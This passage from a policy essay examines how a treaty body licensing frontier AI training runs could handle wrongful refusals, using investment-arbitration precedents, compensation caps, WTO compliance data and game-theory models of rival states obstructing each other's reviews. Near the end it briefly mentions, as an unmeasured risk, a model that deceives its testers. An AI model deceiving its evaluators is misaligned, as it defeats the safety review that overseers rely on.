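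In 2019 the US Supreme Court slightly narrowed the immunity of some organisations. In a case brought by Indian villagers against the World Bank's private lending arm, it held that the main American statute gives international organisations only as much immunity as foreign governments have. Foreign governments can be sued in the United States over commercial activities, such as lending money. Deciding whether a company may train a model is regulation, so this exception would probably not apply, and the treaty that created the training body might grant it full immunity anyway.

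The developer might try to sue State B over its reviewer's vote. But an organisation is normally responsible for its own decisions, and its members aren't liable for them just because they belong. The International Tin Council, which governments had created to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member governments, and the House of Lords ruled in 1989 that the members did not owe its debts.

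### Money and a lost lead

Even a developer that found a way to sue would wait years for compensation. Tecmed waited four and a half years from the refusal to the award, Crystallex eight, and Bilcon more than 11. Tecmed received about a tenth of what it had claimed, and Bilcon less than a fiftieth.

Nobody can say with confidence what an untrained model would have earned. The Tecmed tribunal had a similar difficulty valuing a landfill that had operated for just over two years. It refused to project income over 15 years. Instead, it started from the $4 million Tecmed had paid and added later investments and two years of profit. For State A's developer, a method based on spending might cover the cost of preparing the application and keeping the chips ready.

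Other tribunals have been far more generous. In 2011 Pakistan refused a mining lease for Reko Diq, a large copper and gold deposit. The company had invested more than $220 million by then, as Dawn (2019) reported. In 2019 a tribunal valued the lost project at $4.087 billion, more than 18 times that investment, although the mine had never produced anything. It also awarded $1.753 billion in interest.

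A third method values the chance that the project would have succeeded. IAReporter's *Canada ordered to pay $7 million for botched environmental review* describes a concurring opinion in Bilcon's case by the arbitrator Bryan Schwartz, who analysed the company's loss in that way but agreed on the sum. Suppose State A's developer had a 60 per cent chance of approval after a fair review. Suppose also that an approved run had a 30 per cent chance of producing a model that earned $10 billion, and otherwise earned nothing:

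0.6 × 0.3 × $10 billion = $1.8 billion

Under the rule in Bilcon's damages award, a 60 per cent chance of approval would be too low for the developer to recover any lost profits. If a treaty left the method of calculating damages to the arbitrators, they could therefore award $30 million or $1.8 billion on the same facts.

A payment on this scale would not give back the months in which State B's developer caught up, and it might not deter State B. If State B expected to gain $10 billion from a delay and thought it had a 30 per cent chance of losing the claim, the award would have to be about $33 billion to deter it. No state would sign a treaty with that figure in it. The realistic purpose of compensation is to help a developer survive a wrongful refusal, which matters more to a small company that has rented its chips than to one that owns them and has other uses for them.

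### Terms for a new treaty

The treaty would have to give developers standing to claim compensation themselves, just as they need their own right of appeal. But they should have to use the fast appeal before asking for money. Canada argued that Bilcon should have gone to a Canadian court, which could have ordered a new review, and that it deserved only the cost of doing so. The tribunal did not limit the award in that way. However, a ten-day appeal would be much less trouble than a lawsuit, and a developer that chose to leave its chips idle instead of appealing should not receive compensation for them.

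The developer also needs a respondent that can pay. If the body pays awards from its members' contributions, and States A and B each contribute a quarter of its budget, each would pay $100 million of a $400 million award. State A would be paying for an injury to its own developer, and State B would pay only a quarter of the award even if its reviewer caused the refusal. If only State B pays, the developer has to prove that State B's reviewer caused the refusal, which may be impossible after a secret vote. The body could pay first and then recover the money from any state that the panel found had given its reviewer improper instructions. Members would pay into a fund in advance, so that a developer did not have to pursue them for payment as Crystallex pursued Venezuela.

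A cap on compensation would prevent arguments about future profits. The treaty could cover the proven cost of idle chips for up to 90 days, minus whatever the developer earned by using them for something else. At the rental price assumed earlier, a developer with 100,000 chips could receive at most $432 million. The developer would not be compensated for losing its lead, which is unfair but probably unavoidable.

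Finally, the members would have to waive the body's immunity for these claims. They could limit the waiver to the fund, so that a creditor couldn't seize the body's computers or its inspectors' equipment.

Seabed mining law already has a version of this arrangement. Under Article 22 of Annex III to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority is liable for wrongful acts in the exercise of its powers and the company is liable for its own wrongful acts, in each case for "the actual amount of damage". The Seabed Disputes Chamber can hear such claims, but it is less clear whether an applicant that never obtained a contract could use Article 22. A training treaty should therefore mention refused applicants expressly.

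The European Union is also liable for its institutions' mistakes, but its courts rarely award much for a mistaken refusal. In 2001 the European Commission blocked the French company Schneider Electric from merging with a rival, Legrand. A court annulled the decision because the Commission had not given Schneider a proper chance to answer one of its objections. Schneider, which had to sell Legrand, claimed about €1.7 billion in damages. In 2009 the Court of Justice held that it could recover only the cost of taking part in the Commission's second review of the merger. It could not recover the loss from the fall in Legrand's price, because it had chosen when to sell.

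### Do such claims deter regulators?

Critics say that the threat of a claim makes governments abandon or weaken good rules, an effect they call regulatory chill. McRae warned in his dissent that environmental panels would give less weight to effects on people for fear of a NAFTA claim. The fear is greatest in countries that can't easily afford to defend themselves. Uruguay had a strong case against Philip Morris, but it accepted help with its legal costs from Michael Bloomberg's foundation.

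Defenders reply that states win more of the decided cases than investors do, and that an award of money leaves the government free to keep its rule. They also point out that Tecmed and Crystallex won their permit cases because officials used environmental powers for other purposes, and that Bilcon won because a panel did not follow its own law. On this view, none of the three won because a government had protected the environment too strictly. This is a good answer for Tecmed and Crystallex, but it is harder to defend for Bilcon, since one of the three experienced arbitrators thought the panel had done what the law required.

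The evidence on whether compensation claims deter governments from regulating is mixed, partly because nobody keeps a list of rules that governments decided not to make. The best-known example is plain cigarette packaging. Philip Morris sued Australia over it in 2011, and in 2013 New Zealand announced that it would prepare a similar law but wait for the outcome of the challenges to Australia's. It passed the law in September 2016, after Australia had won. The lawsuit seems to have delayed New Zealand's law, but Ireland and the United Kingdom adopted plain packaging in 2015, while the Australian case was still pending.

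Many governments have decided that the system isn't worth the risk. India ended dozens of its investment treaties from 2016, and its new model treaty makes investors spend five years in the local courts before they can go to arbitration. In 2020, 23 EU countries agreed to end their investment treaties with each other. Ecuador's voters rejected a return to international arbitration in 2024. The EU left the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investments, in June 2025. Treaties can still apply long after a country leaves them. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for another 20 years. NAFTA's replacement ended new claims between American investors and Canada, but earlier NAFTA cases continued. In 2024 the tribunal in *Odyssey Marine Exploration Inc. v. United Mexican States* (2025) awarded an American company about $37 million because Mexico had refused it a permit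 to dredge phosphate from the seabed.

Regulatory chill would be more dangerous in a training treaty than in tobacco or waste regulation. If the body has to pay for wrongful refusals but never for wrongful approvals, it has a financial reason to approve a run it is unsure about. A single award at the $432 million cap would roughly equal the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual regular budget. Scher and colleagues would regard a reviewer who worries about that bill as a serious hazard. Making developers pay for harm from approved runs, as the seabed rules do for contractors, would only partly correct this imbalance, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

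Newer investment treaties suggest a better protection. The EU's agreement with Canada replaces the open-ended promise of fair and equitable treatment with a list of specific wrongs, including manifest arbitrariness and a fundamental breach of due process. A training treaty could allow compensation only if the body had used an unpublished criterion or an excluded ground, let a disqualified reviewer take part, or treated a comparable applicant better without a relevant reason. The body would owe nothing if its reviewers had honestly overestimated the danger of a run, even if a panel later overturned their decision.

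## Would a determined rival keep to the rules?

A sceptic would expect State B's government to follow the rules for years while little depended on them, then break them to stop the one training run it feared. If State B's leaders believe that AI will decide which country dominates the century, they gain more by delaying State A than they could lose through a compensation award or a lost vote. Any competent engineer can write plausible technical grounds for refusal in an afternoon, and if a panel recognises that the refusal is political, nobody can force a great power to obey the panel.

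The claim about the stakes is the hardest to answer. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Washington and Beijing as trapped in a "suicide region", where each knows that the technology may ruin everybody but is more afraid that the other side will get it first. Both governments ignore the risk and race because only the winner gets the prize, while the whole world shares the risk. A government that thinks this way would have little hesitation about conducting a dishonest safety review.

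States have defied international rulings before. The United States refused to comply with the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on its support for armed rebels in Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 award on the South China Sea. A training panel would depend less on State B's obedience if it could approve State A's run itself. State B could easily invent a pretext for refusing, but it would have more to lose by doing so once published findings started to bind its own developers.

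### The case against AI arms control

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the sceptical case in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. Dodge is a scholar at an American defence think tank, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They warn that a country just behind the leader could use international governance to impose "regulatory delay on the leader", which is what State A fears.

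Dodge and Hochberg argue that a treaty would bind the United States more than China. American law generally enforces treaties the United States signs, so American companies would more or less obey. The Chinese Communist Party, they say, would make sure that Chinese companies didn't comply. Since China is behind in models and chips, it would gain from slowing everyone down while it sped up in secret. They see the same pattern in Soviet violations of nuclear agreements and in Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty, which other governments knew about but lacked the will to punish. They add that a side that keeps to such a treaty learns less about the restricted weapons than the side that cheats.

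They also think inspection is hopeless, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change that an inspector could count. They would rather the United States and its allies deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and expertise, and develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

The point about inspection applies better to how people use a model than to how a developer trains it. A frontier training run needs a very large number of chips running for months, which is easier to detect than a phishing email. Dodge and Hochberg reply that people obtain chips despite the controls. Singapore charged three men in 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers, and Chinese organisations have sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. But Dodge and Hochberg's own plan depends on controlling the same chips, so evasion is a problem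 for it too. They concede that nobody yet enforces the controls rigorously.

Versailles is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because the other governments could see the violations and still did nothing. A better-reasoned refusal letter or a faster appeal panel would not have changed that. In a training treaty, the worst case would be State B obstructing State A's declared runs while secretly training its own models, and only intelligence services and inspectors could detect the secret training.

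### What governments do when they lose at the WTO

Dodge and Hochberg say China has a consistent history of taking the benefits of trade agreements and avoiding the obligations. Compliance with trade rulings is a partial check on that claim. Kucik, Peritz and Puig (2022), in *Legalization and Compliance*, examined 158 WTO rulings against governments from 1995 to 2015. They counted a government as complying on time if it changed its policy by the deadline, which fell 11 months after the ruling on average. Just under half complied on time, and the average time to comply was about 16 months.

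| Government | Rulings against it | Complied on time | Share | Average days to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5 | 5 | 100% | 314 |
| China | 10 | 7 | 70% | 314 |
| United States | 58 | 26 | 45% | 527 |
| European Union | 28 | 7 | 25% | 379 |
| Japan | 6 | 1 | 17% | 1,171 |

China thus did better than the United States or the EU, although ten cases are not many. Other assessments of its record differ. CSIS's *How Influential is China in the World Trade Organization?* describes "mixed compliance" that has at times challenged the WTO's norms. Zhou, in *The Impact of the WTO Dispute Settlement System on China*, calls the record impressive but identifies temporary breaches as a problem. Such a breach would be enough for State B to erase a six-month lead.

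These figures, from a period when WTO appeals still worked, show that great powers fairly often change their policies because a panel told them to, even when nobody could force them. But the average dispute concerned about $66 million of goods, less than two weeks of idle chips in State A's data centre would cost, so the figures are weak evidence of how a government would act if it thought its survival was at stake.

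Kucik and colleagues counted how often each appeal ruling stretched an earlier decision to cover a new situation, which is something a panel can control. The predicted chance of compliance on time was 51 per cent for rulings with no such extensions and 23 per cent for those with about seven, though the margins of error are wide. Governments may be punishing judges for making law, as the United States says it is doing. A training panel that wants State B to obey should probably decide only the file in front of it and leave new principles to the treaty's members.

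### Is restraint rational?

Contrary to Dodge and Hochberg, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. If they are right, State B would keep to the rules out of self-interest, and courts would matter much less.

Whether they are right depends on the assumptions made about the contest. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both. Both states pause if their governments think the catastrophe would be bad enough compared with the prize, and both race if they fear it much less. In between, either result can be stable, depending on whether each state trusts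 the other to pause. The leader may also pause while the state behind races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues say the room for a pause looks small now, but they think it is growing as more people come to fear a loss of control.

In their model, states race most readily when they are nearly level. Goldstein and Salib, writing in Lawfare in 2025, argued that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is, because both countries would then get the technology at about the same time and keep the balance of power. Both claims can be true, because near equals have the most to gain both from a truce that holds and from breaking one. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

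### When each rival needs the other's approval

Licensing gives rivals leverage over each other that a simple promise to pause does not. Suppose States A and B each submit one training run in every round, and each can obstruct the other's. Obstruction gives the obstructing state a benefit b and the victim a loss c. The loss is larger than the benefit because the victim's chips sit idle, which helps nobody.

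If there were only one round, both states would obstruct. Each would gain b, lose c and end up worse off than if both had been fair. With further rounds to come, State B has to consider what State A will do next. Let d be the value State B puts on a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. Suppose State A always notices obstruction and answers by obstructing State B's runs for good, and State B does the same in return. By obstructing today, State B gains b once and then loses c − b in every later round. Treating State A fairly is at least as good if:

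d ≥ b / c

With b = 3 and c = 4, State B will keep to the rules only if it values the next round at 75 per cent or more of this one. This is a version of a standard result in game theory. As *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) states it for contracts in general, the threat of permanent mutual defection deters violations if the parties are patient enough and can all see a violation.

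State A will not see every violation, though, since a good pretext looks like a safety finding. Let q be the chance that it recognises an obstruction in the round when it happens. Fairness then holds only if:

q ≥ b(1 − d) / (d(c − b))

For b = 3, c = 4 and d = 0.8, this is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, so State A has to catch three out of four obstructions.

These numbers favor the treaty because they are based on the assumption that a quarter of the victim's loss benefits no one. But the lead mostly passes from one state to the other. If a 90-day delay shifts a lead worth $10 billion from State A to State B and also costs State A $432 million in idle chips, then b / c is about 0.96. State B would then keep to the rules only if it cared about the next round almost as much as this one, which few governments do when they face a crisis or an election.

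### What reasons and panels add

If the body sends State A a one-line refusal, State A might recognise an obstruction three times in ten. If the body has to state its findings, disclose how it treated similar files and answer to a panel, State A might recognise it eight times in ten. Both figures are guesses, but with a threshold of 75 per cent, the difference would determine whether State B keeps to the rules. So written reasons and appeals can restrain even a state that doesn't care about law, as long as it cares about its own next application.

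A panel that can also reverse the refusal can deter State B with a lower detection rate. If the panel acts so quickly that State B gains nothing from detected obstruction, State B collects b only when the obstruction goes undetected. With the same numbers, the required detection rate falls from 75 per cent to about 43. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses similar reasoning about AI agreements in general. Verification makes it harder for a cheat to build up a large lead, which lowers the value of cheating.

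The reversal has to come in time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind, either of which might secretly resume work. Once the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up because it can no longer copy the leader's new ideas. In Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of discovery within those 12 months is enough to deter the follower from cheating. That is lower than 75 per cent because the follower has more to lose. Successful cheating is worth 3.2 to it, compared with 2.5 for keeping the agreement, but discovery leaves it with 1.0.

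But chips keep accumulating during the pause, so the same secret effort gets faster. After two years the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up. The agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months, because the monitoring needed to deter that effort would then cost more than either side gains. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months from the start, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and racing remains a possible outcome throughout. Still, if progress speeds up in this way, a 23-day appeal that is quick enough in the treaty's first year may be too slow in its third.

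### When reciprocity fails

A state that expects to win outright soon has little reason to protect its reputation. Suppose State B thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that this round will settle the contest. Then d can be at most 0.6, which is below the 0.75 needed even when State A notices everything. If both states know which run will be the last one that matters, each will obstruct the other's run, and then neither has a reason to be fair in the round before. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND analysis of the contest between the United States and China, finds that repeating the game, AI "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first all make the competition worse. Cooperation starts to look possible only when Root adds risks that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

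Reciprocity also needs something to retaliate against. In the example, State B must submit more than three runs for every four of State A's, or it will come out ahead even if both states obstruct everything. A country with no frontier developers risks nothing. State A would then have to threaten something outside the treaty, roughly as Salib (2026) recommends in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. Salib thinks that China will not accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade. That might work for the United States, but a smaller State A with a promising developer and nothing that State B needs could make no such threat.

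Honest refusals cause trouble even between equals. Some of State A's runs will be unsafe, and State A may mistake a sound refusal for obstruction and retaliate. Let f be the chance per round that a mistake of this kind, on either side, ends the truce. The truce is then worth less to begin with, so State B loses less by breaking it, and with the same numbers the required detection rate becomes:

q ≥ 0.75 + 4f

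If f exceeds 6.25 per cent, or one round in 16, even certain detection is not enough. A panel therefore helps as much by confirming honest refusals as by exposing dishonest ones. State A is more likely to believe that a refusal was honest if it hears so from neutral engineers than from State B.

Mistakes would do less harm if retaliation were milder. If State A notices every obstruction, seven rounds of mutual obstruction deter State B as well as permanent obstruction would, but seven rounds take three and a half years at two rounds a year. The panel could act faster by ordering State B's next run to wait as long as State A's did, with no retaliation from State B. State B would then lose 4 one round later, equivalent to 3.2 today, which is slightly more than the 3 it gained. It would rather accept the delay than fight, since it would lose 5 in total from endless mutual obstruction. But because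 the penalty barely exceeds the gain, the order would not deter State B if State A missed more than about one obstruction in 16. Delaying a safe run as punishment is also a bad use of a safety review. A fine of the same value would be better if someone could collect it.

The threat of retaliation can also make reviewers too lenient. If State B's reviewer knows that any refusal, however sound, may lead the other state to block the next run by State B's own developer, the reviewer may approve a weak containment plan and expect the same favour later. Both governments would be satisfied and nobody would appeal. Scher and colleagues would probably prefer endless mutual obstruction to this leniency, because obstruction would at least stop the runs.

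### Developers who wear the reviewers down

The same safeguards can help a developer whose run really is dangerous. State A's developer might spend $4.8 million a day on chips, while the body employs a few dozen engineers. For a fraction of one day's spending, the developer could hire lawyers to dispute all 40 control findings, accuse each reviewer of bias, and demand the file on every case the body has closed.

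Persistence sometimes succeeds against much larger agencies. By 1993 the Church of Scientology and its members had brought more than 2,000 lawsuits against the US Internal Revenue Service, which had refused the church a tax exemption and won repeatedly in court. The agency granted the exemption that year. Its officials denied that the lawsuits had affected the decision, but this is hard to believe.

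Repeated attempts also exploit chance. Suppose a panel has a one in ten risk of wrongly overturning a sound refusal, and the developer reapplies five times with small changes. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wins at least once is:

1 − 0.9^5 = 41%

Once the panel has upheld a finding, it should stand until the developer changes what the reviewers objected to. For example, if they objected that one administrator could copy the model, the body should return unread any new application that leaves that administrator's powers unchanged. The treaty could also allow only one appeal per decision, limit its length, and require the developer to raise all its complaints together, just as the body must send all its objections together. A $5 million fee for a failed appeal would pay for several engineers, and a developer of this size could easily afford it, though small companies should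 pay less.

If a developer files 20,000 pages the night before a decision is due, the rules should also pause the deadline while the reviewers read them. Otherwise the reviewers would have to refuse or approve without understanding the filing, and after a few of their refusals are appealed, they may find it easier to approve.

To tell a developer that uses appeals to wear down the process from one that has been wronged, a panel can look at how the appeals are decided. The number of appeals isn't enough, because a developer that State B keeps obstructing will also file many. If neutral engineers have upheld the same finding three times, the developer has a safety problem, whatever State B's motives are.

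### Leaving less to the reviewer's judgement

Much of the problem would disappear if reviewers had less to decide. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that states can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. Shih and colleagues consider how to turn broad aims into concrete, checkable claims, and what kind of research on checking methods both countries would trust. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree on warning signs and enforceable brakes.

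In the log dispute, for example, the treaty could replace the test of "sufficient" containment with a requirement that copying the model take at least twice as long as the interval between log reviews. Copying State A's model would take 40 days, so the developer must check its logs at least every 20 days. With a 60-day interval, the model would fail whichever country it came from. If the developer checks every 14 days and State B's reviewer still refuses on this ground, the refusal is obviously abusive, so q is close to 1. An honest refusal is just as easy to recognise, so f is close to zero.

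But a thief doesn't have to copy the model the way the formula assumes. If somebody compresses the model to a quarter of its size, copying it takes ten days. A developer that checks every 14 days would pass the test but could still lose the model between checks. Developers will also design their security to meet the numbers, and may neglect whatever the numbers leave out. Some important questions, such as whether a model might deceive its testers, have no agreed measure.

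State B would then focus on writing the criteria. It might propose a figure that its own data centres already meet, or insist on the mountain. But State A could challenge a criterion before it applied to any training run. States may also accept fairer figures if they set them two years in advance, when neither side knows whose data centre will fall short.

The body would still need some discretion for dangers that its numerical criteria don't cover. It could approve any run that meets every published criterion unless the neutral reviewers agree in writing on a specific danger that no criterion covers. The reviewers would then have to propose a new criterion for that danger within a few months and apply it to State B's developers as well.
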